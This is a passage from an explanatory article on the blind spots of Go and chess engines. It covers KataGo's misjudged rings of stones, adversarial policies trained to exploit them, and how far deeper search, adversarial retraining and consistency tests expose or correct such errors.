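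Researchers can try to settle this by studying what the networks compute. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examined Leela Zero and found channels that keep an interpretable meaning through many layers. Go was chosen partly because a strong network was expected to represent the number of a group's liberties whatever its size and shape. The ring errors suggest that this was too optimistic. Haoxing Du, who worked on Leela Zero's network, thought at the time that a rough explanation of the ring attack would probably not be hard to find, although a group that had looked into liberty counting hadn't got far.

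Later work has come closer to an answer but hasn't reached one. Ju and colleagues made maps of which points their mixed network draws on when it processes a given point. In one example, the map highlighted exactly the white stones that survived to the end of the game, though these were spread across the whole board. That suggests the network represents which groups are alive, at least in this position. But the researchers chose the example from many possible maps, and such a map doesn't show how the network computes that a group will live.

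They also tested ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and a single distant stone can decide whether it escapes. They froze each network and trained only a small extra output to predict the ladder's result from the network's internal numbers. This output was right in 80.0% of ladders for the mixed network and 59.2% for the convolutional one. The convolutional network's difficulty with distant information therefore extends beyond rings.

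*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's ownership predictions to measure the tension in a game. It adds moves to a position and measures how the predicted owners of other points change. A similar test could add one liberty to a ring and check whether the prediction changes as if the ring had gained several.

Even that would only test the network from outside. To confirm Wu's explanation, someone would have to find the running totals inside the network, change them and check that the evaluation of the ring changes as predicted. Wang and colleagues suggested looking at the channels in layer 26 and perhaps intervening there, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

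## Does deeper search correct the network's errors?

A search with unlimited time would correct every error, because it could follow each line to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. Real searches stop long before that, so they correct the network only if they reach positions the network evaluates accurately and carry those evaluations back to the position on the board.

### How a correction travels back

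If KataGo's network misjudges a ring that the opponent can capture in five moves, a search line that includes the capture still ends with an accurate evaluation, because the ring is no longer on the board.

In Monte Carlo tree search, this evaluation affects earlier positions through averages. Suppose 10,000 visits to a move have averaged 0.95 when the search finds the capture, and every later visit returns 0.05. The average takes another 10,000 visits to fall to 0.50. The engine's choice of move often improves well before the displayed evaluation does. If the next-best move stands at 0.93, it has the higher average after about 230 of those later visits.

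Search doesn't correct the error if the capture lies deeper than the search reaches, or if the policy network gives a necessary move so little probability that the search rarely explores it. Search also fails when the network makes the same error in every position within reach. In a fortress, for example, quiet moves lead only to more positions where the attacker can't get in. Similarly, until the opponent captures a ring, the search keeps averaging positions in which the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe.

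### How the search divides its visits

AlphaGo-style engines choose which move to examine next with a rule called PUCT. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, when the engine is to move, the search picks the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average evaluation from earlier visits to the move, and P(c) is the probability the policy network gives it. n(c) is the number of visits to the move so far, and N is the total for all moves from this position. The constant α sets how much the search explores. The evaluations are from the engine's side, so when the opponent is to move, the search subtracts the second term instead of adding it and picks the move with the lowest total.

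The second term is an exploration bonus. With α = 1, an unvisited move with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.001 × 100 / 1 = 0.1 once the other moves have had 10,000 visits in total. A favourite with a probability of 0.9 and 9,000 of those visits has a bonus of only 0.01. If both moves had the same V, the search would have tried the unlikely one after about 1,000 visits.

But an unvisited move has no average of its own, so KataGo and Leela Zero give it the current position's average minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the search tries more of the likely moves. With a penalty of 0.2, a bonus of 0.1 is not enough, and the search doesn't try the move until about 42,000 visits.

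One visit doesn't help if the network's next evaluation is wrong too. Suppose the unlikely move is the only one that saves a ring, but the network already evaluates the ring as safe. The position after the saving move then looks no better than the others. At 10,000 total visits, having been visited once cuts the move's bonus from 0.1 to 0.05. If its evaluation is the same as the favourite's, the move ends up with about ten of the 10,000 visits. If its evaluation is 0.1 lower, perhaps because the move looks like a waste of a turn, it doesn't get a second visit until the search reaches about 44,000 visits. The search can recognize the saving move's value only after it finds how the opponent captures the ring when the engine plays elsewhere.

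Search can take a long time to find even a short capturing sequence. As long as the network values all moves equally, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the probabilities the policy assigns them. A line that needs three moves with a probability of 1% each gets about one visit in a million.

### KataGo with millions of visits

Wang and colleagues' adversary had won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. They also tested it against far deeper searches by the original network, which had not been trained on rings or barred from passing early. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 when it used ten million.

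Each result comes from only 50 games, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 69% to 91% for the 82% figure and 58% to 84% for the 72% figure. The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be. Even so, searching ten million visits is impractical as a defence because it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals.

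The lower win rates don't prove that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. KataGo might build fewer of them when it searches more. The adversary also predicts KataGo's replies from the policy network alone, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more.

Good evidence supports the second effect. Pelrine looked at the nine games the adversary lost to KataGo at a million visits and found that it had reached a winning position in five of them. When the adversary's search simulated KataGo's search as well as its policy, it found a winning move in all five positions. Two of them needed only 10 simulated visits at each of KataGo's turns, while the hardest needed 100,000. Winning those five games would have raised the adversary's win rate from 82% to 92%.

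To test KataGo's judgement separately, the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. In each, they found the last position where it could still have won and searched it again with more visits. They did the same for six positions from other games, in which the capture came just three moves after KataGo's last chance. The table shows how many positions had each kind of move as KataGo's first choice:

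| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move | Six three-move traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, typically with a threat the opponent must answer. KataGo still chose a wrong move in the sixth trap at a million visits but found the winning move at 2.5 million.

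Search clearly improves KataGo's judgement in the ten positions, but an earlier version of the adversary set them up, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary trained against far deeper searches. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the wins against shallower searches. None of these traps was shorter than five moves.

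Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary partly offsets deeper search by setting up more complex positions. Some of the difference in average trap length could instead come from KataGo escaping the short traps, leaving only the long ones among its losses. Six of the 25 traps in the shallower games were three moves long, and excluding them would raise the average to 7.4 moves, eliminating about half the difference. The researchers think this effect is small because the adversary still won most of its games.

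They also took five random games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win. It chose a losing move in all five. With only five positions tested, the true failure rate at a billion visits could plausibly be as low as 55%. But a billion visits is about a hundred times what engines typically use in computer tournaments. Networks that have trained on rings can also lose when they search deeply, as the next section describes.

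### Errors that a short search removes

The premature pass described earlier is much easier to correct. Two passes end the game, so the search gets the exact result from the rules after two moves. The adversary that used this trick won all 160 test games when KataGo played without search, but only 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search correctly, it won 88% at 8 visits and 8% at 16.

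The three-move ring traps are only slightly longer, yet they took between 50,000 and 2.5 million visits to solve. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much search it takes to correct an error. The probability the policy assigns to those moves matters more, as does whether the network's evaluations improve along the way. The gift attack also loses much of its effect at high visit counts, according to Tseng and colleagues.

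Developers can override the policy to correct a known error. In April 2025, KataGo gained a setting that makes the search examine both passing and other moves properly whenever a pass would end the game, provided it has enough visits. This works because the programmer knows in advance which move the search might neglect, whereas there is no list of the moves that save a ring of stones.

Search also removes many small inconsistencies in chess engines. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two studies by other researchers that gave Stockfish pairs of equivalent positions, such as a position and the same position with the colours swapped. The first searched ten half-moves deep and found noticeable differences in evaluation across more than 40,000 positions. The second reproduced these differences but found that Stockfish was much more consistent with deeper searches, and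 that the differences for each position disappeared beyond a certain depth. Consistent evaluations can still be wrong, though. For example, Stockfish could give +3 to both a drawn fortress and its mirror image at every depth.

On small Go boards, an extremely large search can correct errors that normal analysis misses. KataGo Books describes a 7-by-7 variation in which KataGo has some "value blindness" during live analysis. The algorithm that expands the opening book found and corrected the error. But a 7-by-7 board has only 49 points, compared with 361 on a full board.

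### Why search can favour overrated positions

An engine plays the move it rates highest. A move can get the highest rating because it is good or because the engine overrates it. Suppose 30 moves are equally good, and the engine's evaluation of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest evaluation will be about 0.10 too high on average, even if the 30 errors average zero. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

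Larger errors can make the engine choose the wrong move. If an engine can enter either a fortress that it scores at +3 or a winning position that it scores at +2, it chooses the fortress and gives up the win. A longer search doesn't change this choice as long as the fortress keeps its score.

More search can even make the network's errors more harmful, because it examines more positions and so has more chances to find one that the network badly overrates. If the network badly overrates one position in a million, a search of 10,000 positions will probably include none of them, while a search of a billion will include about a thousand.

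The search limits this effect because it also chooses the opponent's moves. On the opponent's turns, it selects the moves that score worst for the engine, so it avoids positions that the engine overrates. An overrated position affects the engine's choice only if the search finds no way for the opponent to avoid it, or if the alternatives score even worse for the opponent. A real opponent who recognizes that the position is a fortress will play for it, even though the search may have scored that reply as a blunder.

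Errors like these help explain why a longer search doesn't always give a better move. Leela's search switched from a right move to a wrong one in Haque's five-piece chess ending. In one of the ten Go positions above, KataGo found the winning move at 50,000 visits, chose an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to a winning move at 250,000.

### AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol

The best-known case of an engine missing a move is from March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Lee won only the fourth game, after playing an unexpected move 78.

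In an account of the match published through Google, DeepMind's founders wrote that move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo answered it with a mistake at move 79. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 "and then dived on move 87". NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes the post, in which Hassabis explained that an earlier remark about what AlphaGo "thought" referred only to this output.

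In the PUCT example above, a probability of 1 in 10,000 would give move 78 a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 visits to the other moves. AlphaGo's search had probably explored the move very little before Lee played it. But that can't explain the mistake at move 79, because by then the whole search started from the position after move 78.

In a talk in June 2016, Aja Huang of DeepMind suggested two explanations for AlphaGo's wrong answer to move 78. According to notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, the right answer may have been too deep in the tree, or the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. Huang put a question mark after each explanation on his slide. He also wrote there that the latest version had fixed the problem, and he said this version answered move 78 correctly. The forum user who took the notes thought the fix was mostly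 further training.

AlphaGo's 70% estimate before its reply may have been reasonable if a good answer to move 78 existed. The clearer error is that after the mistaken reply, its evaluation did not collapse until move 87. Still, 70% is far below the 99% that KataGo often gives just before it loses a ring.

AlphaGo also played some strange moves once it was behind. SmartGo's *Wishful thinking* describes moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily refute, and attributes them to the way the search averages its results. Suppose AlphaGo has an 11% chance of winning after a quiet move. A threat lowers its chance to 10% if Lee answers, but raises it to 95% if Lee ignores it. If the search spends 2% of its visits on lines where Lee ignores the threat, the average is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 95% = 11.7%. The threat looks better than the quiet move, although any strong player would answer it.

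### Keeping what a search has found

A person analysing a game can often help the search by playing out a line the engine has searched too little. Once the refuting move has been played, the search may find that it works. But when they go back to an earlier position, a new search starts with the same policy network and can miss the move again.

In October 2025, KataGo added an experimental evaluation cache that lets it reuse results from earlier searches. According to the release notes, *Experimental Eval Cache, Bugfixes* (2025), if a user steps into a variation and KataGo finds a good move it had previously missed, it becomes far more likely to solve the same tactic when the user steps back. The feature was off by default at first. KataGo's developer had described an early version in a 2024 note that the forum user hope366 reposted. The cache stores positions that have received a minimum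 number of visits and keeps them between searches, so a later search that reaches one of them can use the earlier result.

The chess users who got lower scores for fortresses by stepping back through their analysis relied on the same idea. It works best when the new search will reach the corrected position anyway. The cache can also preserve a mistake, because a position with many visits may still have a wrong evaluation.

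Someone also has to find the right variation. A user reviewing a lost game can step through the capture of a ring and then go back to the earlier moves. During the game, KataGo has no stored refutation unless it has already searched the capture sequence, and an opponent can build the next ring in a different shape.

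## Does training on the missed positions repair the network?

Training can correct a whole class of positions because it changes the network, whereas a stored search result corrects only one position. The KataGo project has used training against ring attacks since December 2022.

Self-play rarely produces rings, so the developers added them by hand. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of the self-play games used for training began from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. As online players found other kinds of ring, the project added those too, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

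In one week in late 2026, volunteers contributed about 408,000 training games to KataGo's public run. At that rate, a 0.08% share is about 330 games a week and a 0.3% share is about 1,200.

### How a correction spreads backward

The network improved first in positions shortly before the capture. Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that it would take several more networks for the learning to "propagate backward" to earlier positions.

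The delay comes from how self-play produces its training targets. When a ring is about to be captured, it is lost in almost every continuation, so the network quickly learns this from the game results. Twenty moves earlier, the result still depends on whether the opponent attacks the ring, and an opponent that evaluates it as safe may never attack it.

Once the network evaluates the late positions correctly, a search from slightly earlier ones can reach them and find the capture or the defence. This changes the moves and results of games played from those earlier positions, and the next network learns from them. Each new network can therefore learn to evaluate positions a little further from the capture correctly.

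An opponent can still win by making the ring's capture inevitable long before it happens. Wu warned that the improved network was probably still quite exploitable in this way. One method is to give the surrounding stones plenty of liberties, so the engine has to look further ahead to see the danger.

Posts in the Online-Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* describe uneven early progress. Some positions that search had corrected only after millions of visits, if at all, now needed about 5,000. One poster tracked successive networks on a set of ring positions and found that the policy network learned faster than the value network. Another user recognised this from solving Go problems, where a player often knows which move must come first to kill a group, but not whether the group can be killed.

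In one part of the test set, the rings were safe, and the networks should have estimated their owner's win rate at above 90%. Their estimates varied widely. Many had fallen sharply partway through training, apparently because the networks had overcorrected and learned too strongly that rings die. Those estimates had since recovered only partly.

### New adversaries against the patched networks

Even without search, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website.

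The researchers then trained the adversary further against the patched network. The adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues used a new adversary against the strongest network of December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They reported this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's developer, who added positions from both to the training in February 2024. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

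The researchers then trained another adversary, this time against the May 2024 network, and it won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The table shows how each ring adversary did against the network it had trained to beat. The last column compares the total computation behind the adversary, including the earlier versions it grew out of, with the computation behind the network:

| KataGo network | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost |
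|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the remedy | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost than the one behind the 14% given earlier for the original adversary.)

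Anyone who already has an adversary can train a new one with much less computation than these shares suggest. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from the May 2023 adversary and needed only 293 more days on a V100 graphics processor, or about 0.7% of the computation used to train the network. The researchers stopped while its win rate was still rising, because games against deeper searches had come to require so much computation.

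The patches changed how the adversaries played. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it had to specialise because the network had fewer weaknesses left. The next adversary aimed for larger, oblong rings. *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the May 2024 network closed such a ring at move 198, when the ring could no longer be saved, and lost it at move 233.

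### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added new positions only when somebody found a new weakness. Tseng and colleagues automated the process with iterated adversarial training, starting from the June 2022 network and the adversary that had beaten it. Each round had two steps:

1. The victim trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
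2. The researchers froze the victim and trained the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its computing budget.

The 18% share of games against the adversary was a compromise. In preliminary tests, the network's ordinary play often became much weaker when self-play made up 80% or less of the training data, and the network learned to beat the adversary more slowly when self-play made up 95% or more. The researchers aimed for 90% of the data, which meant 82% of games, because the network learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary.

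Every victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, but rarely 100%, even though the adversaries played weakly by ordinary standards. After nine rounds, the final victim could beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, which was trained against that victim, won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512.

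A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted that such training might cycle. The network would learn to avoid rings in one corner, the adversary would move to another corner, and the network would forget how to defend the first while learning to defend the second. The adversary of May 2023 did move its rings to a new place. But the victims in the nine-round experiment didn't forget, probably because games from every earlier round stayed in their training data. They learned more about rings each round, but what they learned did not carry over well to the next variation.

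Most of the variation was in the group inside the ring. In the second round it was very large, in the seventh and eighth it contained kos, and in the ninth it was a small diamond. A human player who knows how to defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against them all.

The researchers also trained two new adversaries against the final victim without using any of the intermediate networks. One won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The other won 91% and 5%, respectively. Deeper search therefore made the final victim much harder for new adversaries to beat, although the ninth adversary still won some games against it when it searched deeply.

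The first of these two adversaries exploited the bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. The opponent normally can't separate the pairs, because if it plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary led the victim to build a ring containing several such joints, surrounded it and threatened to cut one. The victim connected the joint, which filled the ring's last liberty, and lost the whole ring. The victim could have captured one of several adversary stones instead.

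The victim also became weaker at ordinary play over the nine rounds. With each network using 4,096 visits, the final victim lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. The adversarial games may not explain the whole decline, because the researchers had switched off several features of KataGo's normal self-play to simplify the experiment.

### A failed repair or a more expensive attack?

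Tseng and colleagues conclude that all their defences made attacks harder but none made them impossible. Whether that counts as failure depends on what the training was for.

Under the researchers' strictest standard, an engine fails if a player of ordinary skill could have taken over at some point in the game and reliably done much better. Every defended network fails this standard. In the ring attacks that the researchers illustrate, an amateur could save the game by capturing the adversary's group inside the ring. That group has few liberties and cannot escape.

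Another of their standards is how much compute it takes to train an attack. A copy of an engine wins half its games against the original, so training an opponent that wins 50% never needs to take more compute than training the engine itself. The ring adversaries took far less. KataGo's patches did not clearly raise the compute needed relative to the network's, since the adversary used 10% as much as the network before the patches and 9% as much for the May 2024 network. In absolute terms, the adversary's training compute rose from 2,223 to 3,671 days on a V100.

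The patches made search a better defence. The original network still lost 72% of its games with ten million visits per move, whereas the December 2023 network lost 27% with 65,536. The gain was not steady, since the May 2024 network lost 56% with the same number of visits as the December network. The May 2024 adversary later won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, which suggests that the earlier 27% partly reflected a weaker attack.

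Human attackers also had to work harder, at least at first. Pelrine, who had beaten the unpatched engine almost every time, needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the attack designed for it. In the winning game, the decisive threat to the ring also threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones. KataGo let Pelrine capture the tail and then missed its last chance to save the ring. The next adversary's larger rings were easier to use, and with them Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

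Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding one. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 days on a V100, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This favours the defender only if attacks eventually run out, and Wu's point about the huge variety of ring fights gives reason to doubt that they will. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two of the network's errors more or less by chance, and then to exploit them without discovering the rest. On this view, the exact shape an adversary settles on matters little, and patching it gives little evidence of how many errors remain.

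Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still provide a full defence. They see the computation needed to find attacks as the bottleneck and suggest developing faster ways to train adversaries.

One post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* was more hopeful from the start. Image classifiers trained on examples of an attack can remain vulnerable to slightly different noise, but the Go attacks fell into a few clear categories, such as passing too early or misjudging rings. The network might therefore learn the categories one by one until nothing obvious remained, with search making up for its remaining errors. So far, this hasn't happened with the ring attacks. Training reduced the success rate of known versions to a few percent or less, but new versions still worked.

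Training on specific positions can help more when no adversary is looking for the next weakness. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists networks trained on a single Go problem from the 1700s, often called the hardest in the world. The first, from 2019, found key moves that changed how people understood the problem, and a contributor trained a later one for close to a year. Another network was trained for a few months only on 9-by-9 positions, including many that the main networks had badly misjudged. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board size, but it no longer evaluates other board sizes accurately.

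### Training a varied team

All these remedies require someone to find the errors first. Zahavy and colleagues, who gave AlphaZero the Penrose position, tried to avoid this by training a team of chess players with different styles. A single network represented the team, with an extra input to select the player. Training rewarded the players for winning and for behaving differently from one another. A selection method then chose among their ideas.

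The team solved twice as many hard puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, including Penrose positions, and did better than a less varied team. Its players specialised in different openings, and choosing a player to suit each opening made the team about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero.

A team helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten players solves 10% of a set of puzzles. If they all solve the same ones, the team solves 10% too. If their successes are independent, about 65% of the puzzles are solved by at least one player (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real teams fall somewhere in between, because the players share a network and much of their training.

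It is easier for at least one player in the team to find the right answer than to identify which player has found it. If nine players score a fortress as a win and one correctly scores it as a draw, neither taking a majority vote nor choosing the highest evaluation would select the draw.

Varied training might still expose a Go network to more rings than ordinary self-play does. Tseng and colleagues recommend exploring related methods that train against a population of strategies. But Zahavy and colleagues tested their team on puzzles and in ordinary chess games, so their results don't show how it would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

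### KataGo's transformer networks of 2026

In summer 2026, KataGo moved to transformers, the type of network that Tseng and colleagues had found vulnerable to ring attacks. The release notes for version 1.16.5 had announced experimental support for training them. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official version that could play with them. The project added the first transformers to its main training run on 25 August.

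The project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones, and a transformer now has the highest reliable rating in the run. On 15 September, the developers reported that the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems, which they were trying to fix.

AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, switched to the strongest transformer and reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is encouraging, but the improvement may not extend to rings. KataGo's ratings can't show whether it does, because they come from games between KataGo networks, and an error that all of them share would rarely decide those games.

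Nobody appears to have published a test of these transformers on ring positions or an attack by an adversary trained against them. There is reason to expect some improvement, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked had far less training and learned only from its own games, whereas KataGo's run has included ring positions since 2022. Replacing some convolutional blocks with transformer blocks also reduced the error on rings in the experiment by Ju and colleagues.

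Beating the old adversaries would not be enough to confirm that the new networks are repaired. The networks of May 2023 and May 2024 also beat the adversaries that preceded them, but each lost about half its games or more at 4,096 visits to an adversary trained against it.

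## Can a user tell when an evaluation is unreliable?

A 99% evaluation predicts a result but doesn't show how much relevant training the prediction is based on. KataGo may give 99% in an ordinary won endgame, which is common in its training data, and also when the opponent is about to capture a ring of its stones.

The game ends in a win or a loss, so a well-calibrated 99% already expresses all the uncertainty about the result, and adding a margin of error would not help. But calibration holds only on average across many positions, and a user wants to know whether the current position is an exception. A network could show this by evaluating unfamiliar positions near 50%, but training hardly rewards that, so the user has to look for other evidence.

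### Consistency tests

A user can find some errors without knowing the right answer. If two positions must have the same true value and an engine evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied four such tests to Leela Chess Zero, using 400 visits per position.

The first test swaps the colours and flips the board, so that White gets Black's position and the reverse. The second rotates or reflects positions that have no pawns or castling rights, where direction makes no difference. The third plays a forced move, which cannot change the true value because the player has no choice. The last plays the move Leela recommends, which should hardly change the evaluation. The rotation test used randomly generated positions, and the others used middlegames from master-level games. The table shows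 how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Test | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is 25 percentage points of expected score. The differences in the worst cases were much larger. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack. After the move, Black's chance was 0%.

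Leela's good result on colour swaps is probably due largely to its design. AlphaZero-style networks receive the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the swapped position is almost the same input.

More search reduced the inconsistencies. For recommended moves, the share of positions with differences above 0.25 fell from 11.2% without search to 0.2% with 400 visits and 0.03% with 3,200. Inconsistencies were more common in positions that an algorithm had repeatedly altered to make Leela less consistent. At 1,600 visits, rotation changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of these positions, compared with 0.05% of random ones.

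Stockfish 15.1 also failed all four tests. Its older handwritten evaluation was more consistent than its neural network when each version searched enough positions to match Leela's strength. The handwritten version had to search about 50 times as many positions to reach that strength, and most of its advantage disappeared when both versions searched the same number.

If an engine fails a consistency test, it has misjudged at least one of the two positions. Passing is only weak evidence that its evaluations are right because, as Fluri and colleagues point out, it can make the same mistake in both. In Go, playing the recommended move would expose an error about a ring of stones only when the engine's evaluation collapses, which is often too late to save the stones.

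A test can expose a blind spot only if it changes the feature that causes it. The pairs of Go positions described earlier did this by opening a ring. Zahavy and colleagues similarly added or moved pieces in drawn chess fortresses without changing the result. Stockfish did better on several of the variants than on the original, including one in which the attacker had much more material. But these researchers already suspected rings and fortresses. A user who doesn't know which feature is causing an error has no obvious reason to change that one.

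### Adding harmless stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for edits to Go positions that reveal an engine's errors. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually deep inside territory that already belonged to one player.

Go has no table of true values, so a strong KataGo network with 800 visits served as the judge, with the best move from the original position given to it as a hint. A stone counted as harmless if it changed the judge's win rate by no more than 10 percentage points compared with a pass. The attack on the evaluation succeeded if the tested engine's win rate was within 15 percentage points of the judge's before the change and at least 50 away after it. The attack on the move succeeded if the engine switched from a good move to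 one that lowered the win rate by at least 50 percentage points.

The researchers tested KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table shows the share of games in which they found at least one successful attack with up to two stones:

| KataGo's visits | Wrong evaluation | Wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
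| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

In one example, KataGo with 50 visits stopped trying to kill a large white group and saved four stones of its own instead. Three amateurs reviewed 100 of the examples. They agreed that the added stones were harmless in all of them, quickly in 90% and after more thought in the rest. They could confirm every wrong move that KataGo and the other engines made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, because the remaining errors were subtler.

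These percentages count games in which the engine failed on at least one altered position, so they are not error rates. An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions, and with 50 visits, the attack on the evaluation tried about 76,000 of them per game. Someone who adds a few stones by hand will almost always see nothing unusual. The method also needs a judge that is right when the tested engine is wrong. A user can use a longer search by the same engine as the judge, but that often fails to correct the engine's evaluation of a ring.

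The problem arose partly because the networks relied too much on where the last move was played. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move, without search, fell from 84% to 58%.

### The same tests on language models

In 2025, Hu and colleagues extended consistency tests to six language models that judged chess positions from text. Even in the best result, only 10.6% of 500 pairs of original and rotated positions received evaluations within three pawns of each other. Many answers wrongly called the rotated position illegal.

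These refusals can make a consistency score misleading. Depending on the model, only 32 to 366 of the 500 pairs had two ordinary scores, so an average over those pairs leaves out most of the failures. In the other tests of equivalent or nearly identical positions, the more consistent models were usually also closer to Stockfish's evaluations. The top two were an exception, because GPT-5.1 was the most consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the closest to Stockfish.

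### Evaluations that stay flat

Chess players often let an engine run until its evaluation settles, which is sensible because a shallow search can be far off. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) gives an extreme case from a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. The highest evaluation of any starting position was +5.89 at a depth of 10 half-moves, about +1.16 at depth 15, and +0.81 at depth 30.

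In a fortress, a stable evaluation can be a sign of error. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, reasoned that a deeper search of a won position should get closer to the win, so the score should rise. If the score is high but stays the same at every depth, the engine may have found no way to make progress. Another sign is that several moves have nearly the same score, since it doesn't matter which one the attacker plays.

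They tested this on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual with two of the strongest engines of the time, Rybka and Houdini, at depths from 2 to 20. Both engines' scores levelled off in all 12 positions. In the locked position from Hazai's 1970 queen sacrifice, Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth.

Grandmaster Miguel Illescas had suggested much the same rule to a colleague from the Deep Blue team. If the best moves all have the same stable score, he wrote to Friedel, "it means there is no win". One of Guid and Bratko's own positions is a counterexample. Its leading moves had flat scores up to depth 20, but White could win by giving up two of the last three pawns. With its default settings, Rybka did not recommend this even at depth 30. When the researchers made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the winning move ranked first from depth 17 onward, and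 its score had been rising from the start.

When a large advantage stops growing, the user can therefore have the engine score every legal move and look for one with a lower but rising score. In this position, searching all moves to depth 12 took less than ten seconds on a computer of the time.

A score can also stay flat because the evaluation is crude. An older version of Rybka gave 4.92 to every won position with a king and rook against a king whenever it searched at least four half-moves ahead without finding checkmate, so the score didn't distinguish the moves that made progress. At depth 10, Rybka failed to win 19 of 100 such games that began 16 moves from mate.

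Guid and Bratko did not test a matching set of won positions, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from their data, and they called for a larger trial. It is also unclear how flat a score has to be. In the forum thread *Endgame fortress handling*, a participant points out that scores drift a little even in complete fortresses as piece mobility changes, and recommends a threshold of half a pawn. That threshold would have flagged the Penrose position with the engine whose score never moved, but not with Komodo 10, whose score rose by almost five pawns.

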